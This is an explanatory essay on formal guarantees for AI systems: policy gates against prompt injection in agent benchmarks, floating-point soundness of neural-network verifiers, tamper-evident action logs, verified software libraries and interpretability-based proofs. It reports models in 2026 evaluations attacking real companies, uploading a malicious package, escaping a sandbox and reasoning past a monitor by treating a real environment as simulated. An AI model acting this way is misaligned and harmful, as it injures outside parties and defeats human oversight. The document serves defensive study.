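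Some rules fall between these extremes and look precise until someone tries to encode them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example "do not share sensitive data", where the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the context. Ordinary sentences can also have several legitimate readings. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence and certifies a translation if it matches at least one of them. This rules out many errors but cannot show which reading the writer intended.

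Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how much of a typical policy ordinary programs can enforce. In three benchmarks, they found 93 of 126 requirements (74%) enforceable, nearly all with simple checks. The rest concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. The 74% is probably too high for agents in general, because they chose two of the benchmarks for their already precise rules and had a language model write verifiable rules for the third. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify.

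Engineers can often replace a vague rule with a precise one that covers part of it. One airline policy forbids an AI agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets nothing, and the agent can still promise compensation in a message. Similarly, a shop that wants to prevent deception could require every amount in its agent's messages to match its records. This would stop false bills but not misleading omissions.

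### What partial rules still prevent

Supporters of formal rules reply that a specification can be worth enforcing even if it doesn't capture everything people care about. The banking tests in *NOMOS* are good evidence for this. Attackers planted instructions with nine different goals in material that the agent read. Seven of those goals involved sending money to an account that the user had neither named nor paid before, and one rule about recipients covered all seven, however the attacker worded the request. In tests with two models, the gate refused every call directed at the attacker's account or password, using three rules in total, none of which had to define "malicious".

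As expected, the rules did not stop every attack. In 8 of 288 attacks on one model and 11 of 140 on the other, the agent followed the planted instruction but paid someone already in the user's payment history, which the rule allows. One user who had only asked a question lost $40,000 in four simulated payments of this kind.

Partial rules can also forbid what people want. A similar rule let the workplace chat assistant write only to people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3% when nobody was attacking. Users routinely ask such an assistant to act on something it finds in a message, and a rule about who named the target cannot distinguish those requests from an attack. So the reply holds where people can describe the harmful act using recorded facts and legitimate work seldom fits that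 description. Payments often meet both conditions, but open-ended office work often doesn't.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Most current evaluations compare one formal object with another, or use a language model to judge whether a translation seems right. A direct test would check the formal rules against what the policy's writers intended. Before anyone translates the policy, its writers could prepare several hundred cases, including borderline ones, with the verdict they want for each, and keep them from the translator. Researchers would then run the finished gate on these cases and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Because the cases come from the writers' intentions rather than the formal rules, they can expose missing rules as well as faulty ones.

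Such cases have to be new to the developers too. *NOMOS* revised its banking policy after seeing the agent's results on harmless tasks, and acknowledges that these results are not an independent test.

A blind comparison would cover rules that no test case reaches. Readers would see a policy clause beside a plain description of a formal rule and judge whether the two match, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the rule. Some of the rules should contain planted errors, to show how many mistakes the readers miss. The descriptions should come from a fixed template, because a language model might describe a plausible rule instead of the actual one. If model-written rules did as well as hand-written ones on both tests, including for clauses with words like "sensitive", the objection that translation undermines the proof would be much weaker.

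The readers will sometimes disagree because the policy is ambiguous. *NOMOS* compared its reference rules with a language model's judgements, and 43 of the 77 disagreements came from wording that allowed two interpretations. The most common question was whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes or only the next one. If the policy's authors cannot agree on that, they have to rewrite the policy before anyone can translate it correctly.

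## Whether a guarantee holds for the system as deployed

Even a correct proof of the right rule is about a mathematical object, such as a network that calculates with exact numbers or a gate that receives every action. Users deal with a program that runs on particular hardware, with particular settings, and is connected to other programs. The guarantee holds for that program only if its differences from the mathematical object don't affect the proved property, and most proofs assume that they don't.

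### When the order of addition changes the answer

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, enough to store every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. Just above that, it can store only even numbers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of these, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2⁵³.

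Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in different orders:

| Order of addition | Result in double precision | Exact sum | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | Exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In the first row, rounding removes each 1 separately. In the second row, the 1s first add up to 2, which is large enough to remain after rounding.

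The last column shows what a verifier would compute if it added the numbers in that order, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Both ranges contain the exact sum. A verifier that used the second order would therefore correctly prove that the exact sum is greater than 2⁵³. But a machine that adds in the first order outputs 2⁵³, so the claim is false for that machine's output.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practical soundness if they contain every result that the deployed program could produce. Verifying in higher precision does not give practical soundness, because it only brings the verifier closer to the exact result, which the deployed program may never output.

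Each neuron's input is a sum like this one, often with thousands of terms. A GPU splits the work between many small processors, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next. Even ten numbers can be grouped in about 34 million ways. Interval bounds would be practically sound if the verifier knew which orders give the lowest and highest results, but finding those orders takes much more computation. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible solution.

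None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound, and someone who designed a network for the purpose could mislead all of them.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

The 2⁵³ example is extreme because most networks never add numbers of such different sizes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect on ordinary image classifiers and developed a check that accounts for it.

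The method starts from the margin m, the gap between the network's highest score and a rival label's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If someone may alter the image by a distance of at most ε, the label is safe whenever

m > Lε.

If the margin is 0.9, the constant is 2 and the distance is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is less than 0.9, so the certifier accepts the image.

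Rounding breaks this argument because it can shift the scores by a fixed amount, however close two images are. Increasing L doesn't help, since Lε still shrinks to zero as the images get closer. Murray instead keeps L and adds a separate allowance for rounding on the original image and every image within the permitted distance. If the allowance in this example were 0.0001, the margin would have to exceed 0.6001.

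Murray first looked for mistakes by an earlier certifier whose proof assumed exact arithmetic. In three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. The certifier was intended for distances between 0.141 and 0.3, and a search at those distances around every certified test image found no mistakes. The search could have missed some, but this is fairly strong evidence that rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks of this kind. The certifier's own proof could not have shown this because it did not account for rounding.

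Murray's check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every false certificate the search found. On most of the networks, it certified nearly as many correctly classified inputs as the exact-arithmetic check. The shortfall was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but engineers can recover most of it by measuring a high-precision run of the network before release.

Murray proved the theory behind the check in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified Python implementation. FlashProve's everyday verifier has the same kind of gap between theory and software. Murray's theory also covers only networks built from dense layers and activation functions that introduce no rounding of their own, such as ReLU. It does not cover the softmax in a language model's attention layers.

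### Proving properties of the code

Another response is to verify the code that runs the network instead of an idealised version of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what this can reveal. The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994, because the computer rounds up the denominator.

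A software verifier can find such errors because it reasons about the rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs, which ranged from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The software-verification competition SV-COMP has included these programs since 2026, and most tools improved greatly after an earlier version of the test set appeared. For now, verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle far larger networks than those that examine the code.

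### Counterexamples near a boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which verifier is right. The annual competition for neural network verifiers used to accept counterexamples that were outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could dispute the earlier claim that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1 by submitting x = 1.00005, which is outside that range. Another tool could correctly prove the claim, and the organisers could have accepted both answers.

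Ladner and colleagues report that, under the revised rule for 2026, the input must now meet the original limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output clearly breaks the claim, the counterexample is valid, and tools that answered "holds" lose points. If the output breaks the claim only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools.

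This prevents the tolerance from turning a true claim into a false one. However, the organisers' run also uses floating point, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on their software version and fail on another, or the reverse. Using a single version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but a customer's machine may still give a different output. Because of similar rounding differences, Karvonen and colleagues also had to allow for occasional mismatches when they reran language models to check a provider's answers.

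### What a policy gate takes for granted

A policy gate that compares whole numbers of cents avoids rounding problems, but its guarantee holds for the deployed system only if every consequential action passes through the gate and the facts the gate uses match reality. LeanGuard's theorem, for example, does not cover a refund that bypasses LeanGuard.

Either assumption can fail even when the gate works correctly. A shop might route its agent's refund tool through the gate but also give the agent a web browser logged in to the payment company's website, where it could issue a refund without the gate checking it. Or the payment database might update only at night. If an employee refunds a customer by phone in the morning, the database will still show 80 dollars available that afternoon, and the gate will approve a second refund.

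Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, state such assumptions explicitly. Their design divides an agent system into four parts:

1. A planner, normally a language model, proposes an action.
2. A gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision.
3. An effector carries out allowed actions.
4. A recorder signs each event and includes a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

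A validator later checks the record. Suppose the gateway denies a share purchase. If the record shows that the denied request still led to a purchase, the validator rejects the run. But if the purchase happened and left no trace in the record, the validator can't detect it.

Rhodes and Kang explicitly assume complete recording, meaning that the recorder seals an entry for every lasting change or outside effect within the system's declared boundary before it takes effect. The probability that this assumption fails is ε_tc. Two further terms cover inputs that the system used without declaring them and errors in the recorder's clock. Under their soundness theorem, an accepted run can break a guarantee only if there is a forged signature, a hash collision or one of these three failures.

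Cryptography makes the first two extremely unlikely, so the other three determine how strong the guarantee is. If one run in 1,000 has an unrecorded change, stronger signatures will not lower that rate. Rhodes and Kang state that they claim no more soundness than these operational controls provide.

They also propose giving only the effector the passwords and keys needed to change anything, which would make unrecorded changes less likely. An agent that found a route around the gateway would then have no credentials to use. The shop's agent, for example, would lose its logged-in browser. This restriction would not correct an out-of-date payment database or cover effects outside the declared boundary.

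A preliminary prototype on a single machine added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of tasks. It rejected the bypasses and altered records that Rhodes and Kang inserted as tests. Those tests show that the validator works on the record it receives, but they do not measure ε_tc, which depends on how a company manages its passwords and software.

### Tests that were not isolated

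In 2026 a false assumption about the environment led to real break-ins. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks, in exercises where a model had to find a secret on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the models with internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew.

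In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

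Anthropic had run the models without their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, which was reasonable only if the environment was sealed. The environment was not sealed, and little else protected real companies from the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after a longer investigation found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the open connection made the harm possible, but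 the models' behaviour contributed to it.

The investigation also tested which monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Although this monitor was a separate component, it relied on the model it was checking to establish whether the environment was real. Network traffic logs would have been a better source for that.

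Incomplete records also affected the review. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed other transcripts in which a model had internet access, including those of a fourth incident from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

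Much of the software that AI systems run on contains errors that attackers can exploit, and proofs can now remove some of them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz also supplied the starting point for the work.

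OSS-Fuzz uses small test programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to detect crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that the programs could not crash on any input up to a set size. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the limit was 64 MB, and Rocq checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines.

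The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote proofs for the repaired versions, so a proof may not apply to an older copy already installed.

The proofs concern compiled machine code, which makes them more useful in deployment than proofs about source code. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program, but these proofs apply to the instructions that the processor executes, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Their scope is still narrow. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different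 instructions. An application might also call a library's functions in ways that the test programs never did.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that one component, the Linux kernel code that handles the zlib compression format, follows the format's published standard, which is a much stronger property than never crashing.

An earlier experiment with zlib shows where errors can remain after such a proof. kirancodes.me describes a version written in Lean, and a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. A Claude agent then ran the program more than 105 million times with unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the agent found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.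 One was in the runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs depend on.

How much the library proofs protect an AI system depends on the kind of attack. If an agent opens a malicious file with one of the verified libraries, the file cannot, within the proof's limits, exploit a memory error to take over the machine. But the file can still contain the sentence "send the customer list to this address", which the library will correctly pass to the model. The proofs also don't cover the model's weights or the model's GPU software, which uses many threads.

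They also would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, where the models mostly used weak passwords, exposed credentials and systems that required no login. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better case for verified software, because the agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A proof could have excluded that flaw if it had covered the right property.

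### Testing the assumptions in service

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers who use its models without the usual safeguards to check the isolation directly. The main steps are:

1. Before every evaluation, verify that the only outside connection leads to the model itself.
2. Under close supervision, with no internet access, have the model try to escape, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
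3. Confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for targets elsewhere.
4. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if it goes outside the permitted scope.

The second step uses the model's ability to find weaknesses that a checklist would miss. But a failed escape is weaker evidence that the environment is secure than a successful one is that it isn't, since the model might not try its hardest. An engineer should also test the connection from inside the environment with an ordinary program, because that test does not depend on the model's cooperation.

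The best test of a policy gate compares its log with a record that the agent cannot change. If the bank's statement lists 1,000 refunds by the agent and the gate's log contains only 997 of them, three refunds bypassed the gate. If the log contains all 1,000, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of refunds bypass the gate, as long as future refunds resemble these. Staff could also check the facts the gate relies on by comparing a sample of its payment records with the bank's records at the time of each decision.

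To test whether rounding undermines a proof about a neural network, engineers can run the deployed network and a high-precision version on the same inputs. If the proof leaves a margin of 0.01 and the outputs never differ by more than 0.00001, rounding is unlikely to change a decision. A difference of 0.008 would be a reason to stop relying on the proof. This method tests only a sample of inputs, so it cannot replace a bound like Murray's where one is available.

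A verified library needs simpler checks. The operator can compare a hash of the installed file with the hash of the file the theorem covers, and make the application reject inputs larger than the proof allows. Operators need to repeat all these tests after each update, and on a schedule in between, because a setting can change without anyone noticing. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not discover any of them until late July.

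## Whether understanding a network makes it cheaper to prove things about it

Most guarantees that hold in deployment today concern the software around a language model, such as a gate or a library. Proofs about the model itself have stalled, partly because general methods like bound propagation use the network's weights without any explanation of what those weights do. A programmer who proves a large program correct relies on its structure. For example, the programmer can prove once that a function sorts a list, then reuse that result in the rest of the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover such structure from a trained network, and some researchers hope it will shorten proofs in the same way.

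Researchers often describe a network's structure in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that they think produces a particular behaviour, such as the units in an image classifier that together recognise a stop sign. To test this, they replace the activations outside the circuit with other values, which is called patching, and check whether the behaviour persists.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

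This line of work began with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained a very small transformer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformer has a single attention layer, and they trained 151 copies from different random starting points. A computer can try all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it soon becomes impossible for longer inputs, since ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

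The weights implement a simple mechanism in which the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, so a 60 gets about 53% of the attention even if the other three numbers are all 59.

The first reduction in computation comes from the way attention averages its inputs. For example, on the input 10, 25, 60, 40, the model's total evidence for any wrong answer is the average of its evidence on 10, 10, 60, 40 and on 25, 25, 60, 40, leaving aside the order of the numbers. If the model answers both of these correctly, it must also answer the original input correctly. A proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order, which leaves on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, cases. Proofs that need even less computation also use the model's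 bias toward larger numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Uses the averaging | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Also uses the preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. With no explanation, that means a score for each of 64 answers to each of 16.8 million inputs. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower.

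A mistaken explanation cannot make these proofs unsound. The written part of each proof shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation just gives a low bound on the accuracy. The explanation is therefore not part of the trusted base, just as a solver that supplies a certificate is not.

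Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the averaging proof and 100 variants that needed less computation. Strategies that left less of the model unexplained tended to give shorter proofs. Among variants of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, but the relationship was loose. In the group with the clearest trend, the match accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

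A guarantee of 95% over all inputs is much broader than local robustness around one input. But it doesn't specify which inputs make up the other 5%, and an attacker would look for those.

### How small errors add up

The proofs that take the least computation guarantee lower accuracy because they bound parts of the calculation separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The y's cancel, so the sum is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part adds 0 and −11, so it can guarantee only −11. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move the −y into the first part before taking worst cases, which gives the bound of −1. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy in the last row of the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

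Sometimes no such knowledge is available. In these models, one pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, and each matrix has a small remainder that fits no known pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

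They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not lead to short proofs. One alternative they mention is to estimate the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. That would give up soundness, and an adversary could search for inputs on which the errors do build up.

### Other tasks and automatic proofs

Two follow-ups from 2024 extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* covers models that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. It explains and proves how their ReLU layer works, which earlier studies had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used proofs to compare explanations of a model that two earlier studies had explained in conflicting ways. Its new explanation produced tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

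Grading explanations may be the best current use of compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. (Jaburi had helped to write one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.)

In all this work, people had to devise a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, outlines a way to generate the proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and limits how far the reconstruction can be from the real activations:

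error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + e

Here K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and e is the new error the layer adds. Suppose a model has 12 layers, each with a K of 2 and an e of 0.01. The limit on the error after the last layer is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, some 4,000 times the error one layer adds.

The resulting bound is vacuous for a complete model, meaning no better than what anyone could assert without a proof. The main experiments used a model with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound was informative within a single MLP layer (a layer of ordinary neurons, which alternates with the attention layers).

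Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The researchers retrained the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% before. The explanation is now simpler, but the bound for the whole model still can't be proved.

### Circuits that provably match the network

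Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked in the other direction and used a verifier to make explanations more reliable. Their program starts with a whole image classifier and tries to remove one part at a time. It joins the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network, and α,β-CROWN tries to prove that their outputs stay close. The method can give three guarantees:

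- **Input robustness:** the circuit's scores stay within a set tolerance of the full network's scores for every input in a region, while everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values.
- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the scores stay within the tolerance for all values that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

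Definitions of a minimal circuit vary in strictness. Suppose a circuit has three parts that contribute 3, 5 and −5 to a score, for a total of 3. Removing any one part changes the total, so the circuit is minimal in a weak sense. But removing the 5 and the −5 together leaves the total at 3, so the circuit fails a stronger definition, which requires that removing any set of parts change the total. The strongest definition requires that no smaller circuit anywhere in the network produce the same total.

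The table compares ordinary circuit discovery, which tests sampled inputs, with the version that proves input robustness. Sizes are averages, counted in neurons for the digits and in filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across an image) for the rest.

| Images | Size, by sampling | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Size, with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
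| Small colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views from an aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with proofs held throughout the region, as the proofs guaranteed, and they were only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. This is a good reason to distrust explanations that researchers have tested only on examples.

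The work by Hadad and colleagues doesn't show that understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove things about it, because the verifier had to analyse the full network as well as the circuit. Reusing the result could save computation later. Suppose one proof shows that each of the circuit's scores is within 0.1 of the network's, and a second shows that the circuit scores the correct label at least 0.5 above any other. The network must then score that label at least 0.3 above any other, and the second proof involves only the circuit. The first proof still has to be feasible, and Hadad and colleagues name the limited scale of current verifiers as their main constraint.

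*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that its method will find the same circuit after limited changes to the examples used in the search. This stability makes an explanation easier to trust, but does not by itself bound the network's behaviour.

Researchers usually explain a stand-in for part of a language model. They train a second network to imitate a layer using a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and then label the features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how reliable those labels are. In one case, rewording a request about culturing a pathogen changed the dominant features to ones about workplace culture.

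Researchers proved limits on the mismatch between GPT-2's layers and their stand-ins, and special training reduced the limit for one layer by about 90%. Of the 20 most active features, only two or three could be proved to stay active when words were replaced with synonyms. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording: its predicted next token changed for 21% of single-word substitutions. Each proof covers only one layer and starts from activations collected at that layer, because the tools cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

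### The neuron findings of late 2026

Stand-ins would be unnecessary if people could read the model's own neurons. The standard view was that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view rests on misread evidence and poor tools. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

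*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Facts were spread over many neurons,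 most of which represented related concepts.

These findings could remove one source of error, the mismatch between a model and its stand-in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, already trace circuits directly on neurons. But being able to interpret neurons is not enough to make proofs short, because a proof also has to cover whatever the descriptions of those neurons leave out.

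The best measurements of what they leave out come from Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active per layer for each token, apart from a group that the researchers did not touch. Suppose each of the other 3,776 can change a score by at most 0.01. If their effects are random, they typically add up to about 0.6. A worst-case proof has to allow for nearly 38, unless someone can show why the effects never all push in the same direction.

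The descriptions of the strong activations are also approximate. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. That is impressive for a short description, but a proof would need an upper bound on the damage that remains.

Larger models may also need longer proofs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Different tokens can require different neurons, so a proof about many inputs would have to cover more neurons than any one token uses.

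Another difficulty is that a neuron's role may depend on which other neurons are active. Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture of a neuron. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might have a quite different role when a neuron for socks is also active. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". That judgement seems right for proofs so far, since none of these studies derives a bound on a model's behaviour.

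The findings may matter sooner for audits, which can use explanations without proofs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

### A result that would change the outlook

The most persuasive result would be a non-trivial bound on a safety-relevant behaviour of a model as large as those in public use. For example, researchers might prove that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters reveals a password from its instructions in fewer than 1% of a precisely defined set of conversations. A program can recognise the password, so the proof would not need a definition of honesty. There are far too many possible conversations to test one by one.

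To show that understanding the network made the difference, researchers should repeat the proof without the explanation, using the same amount of computation. If the bound stayed the same, the improvement would have come from a better verifier. They should also test whether the proof works on the next version of the model. The strategies of Gross and colleagues worked on all 151 of their models, but those models had all learned the same task in much the same way.

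A useful bound for the whole 33-million-parameter story model would be an earlier sign of progress, especially if the same method then worked on a model ten times larger. The work of writing such proofs is probably not the main obstacle, since Claude has already written a great deal of proof for software libraries. If bounds kept becoming vacuous as models grew, even with AI systems searching for explanations, that would support the suspicion that some of the errors have no structure to find.
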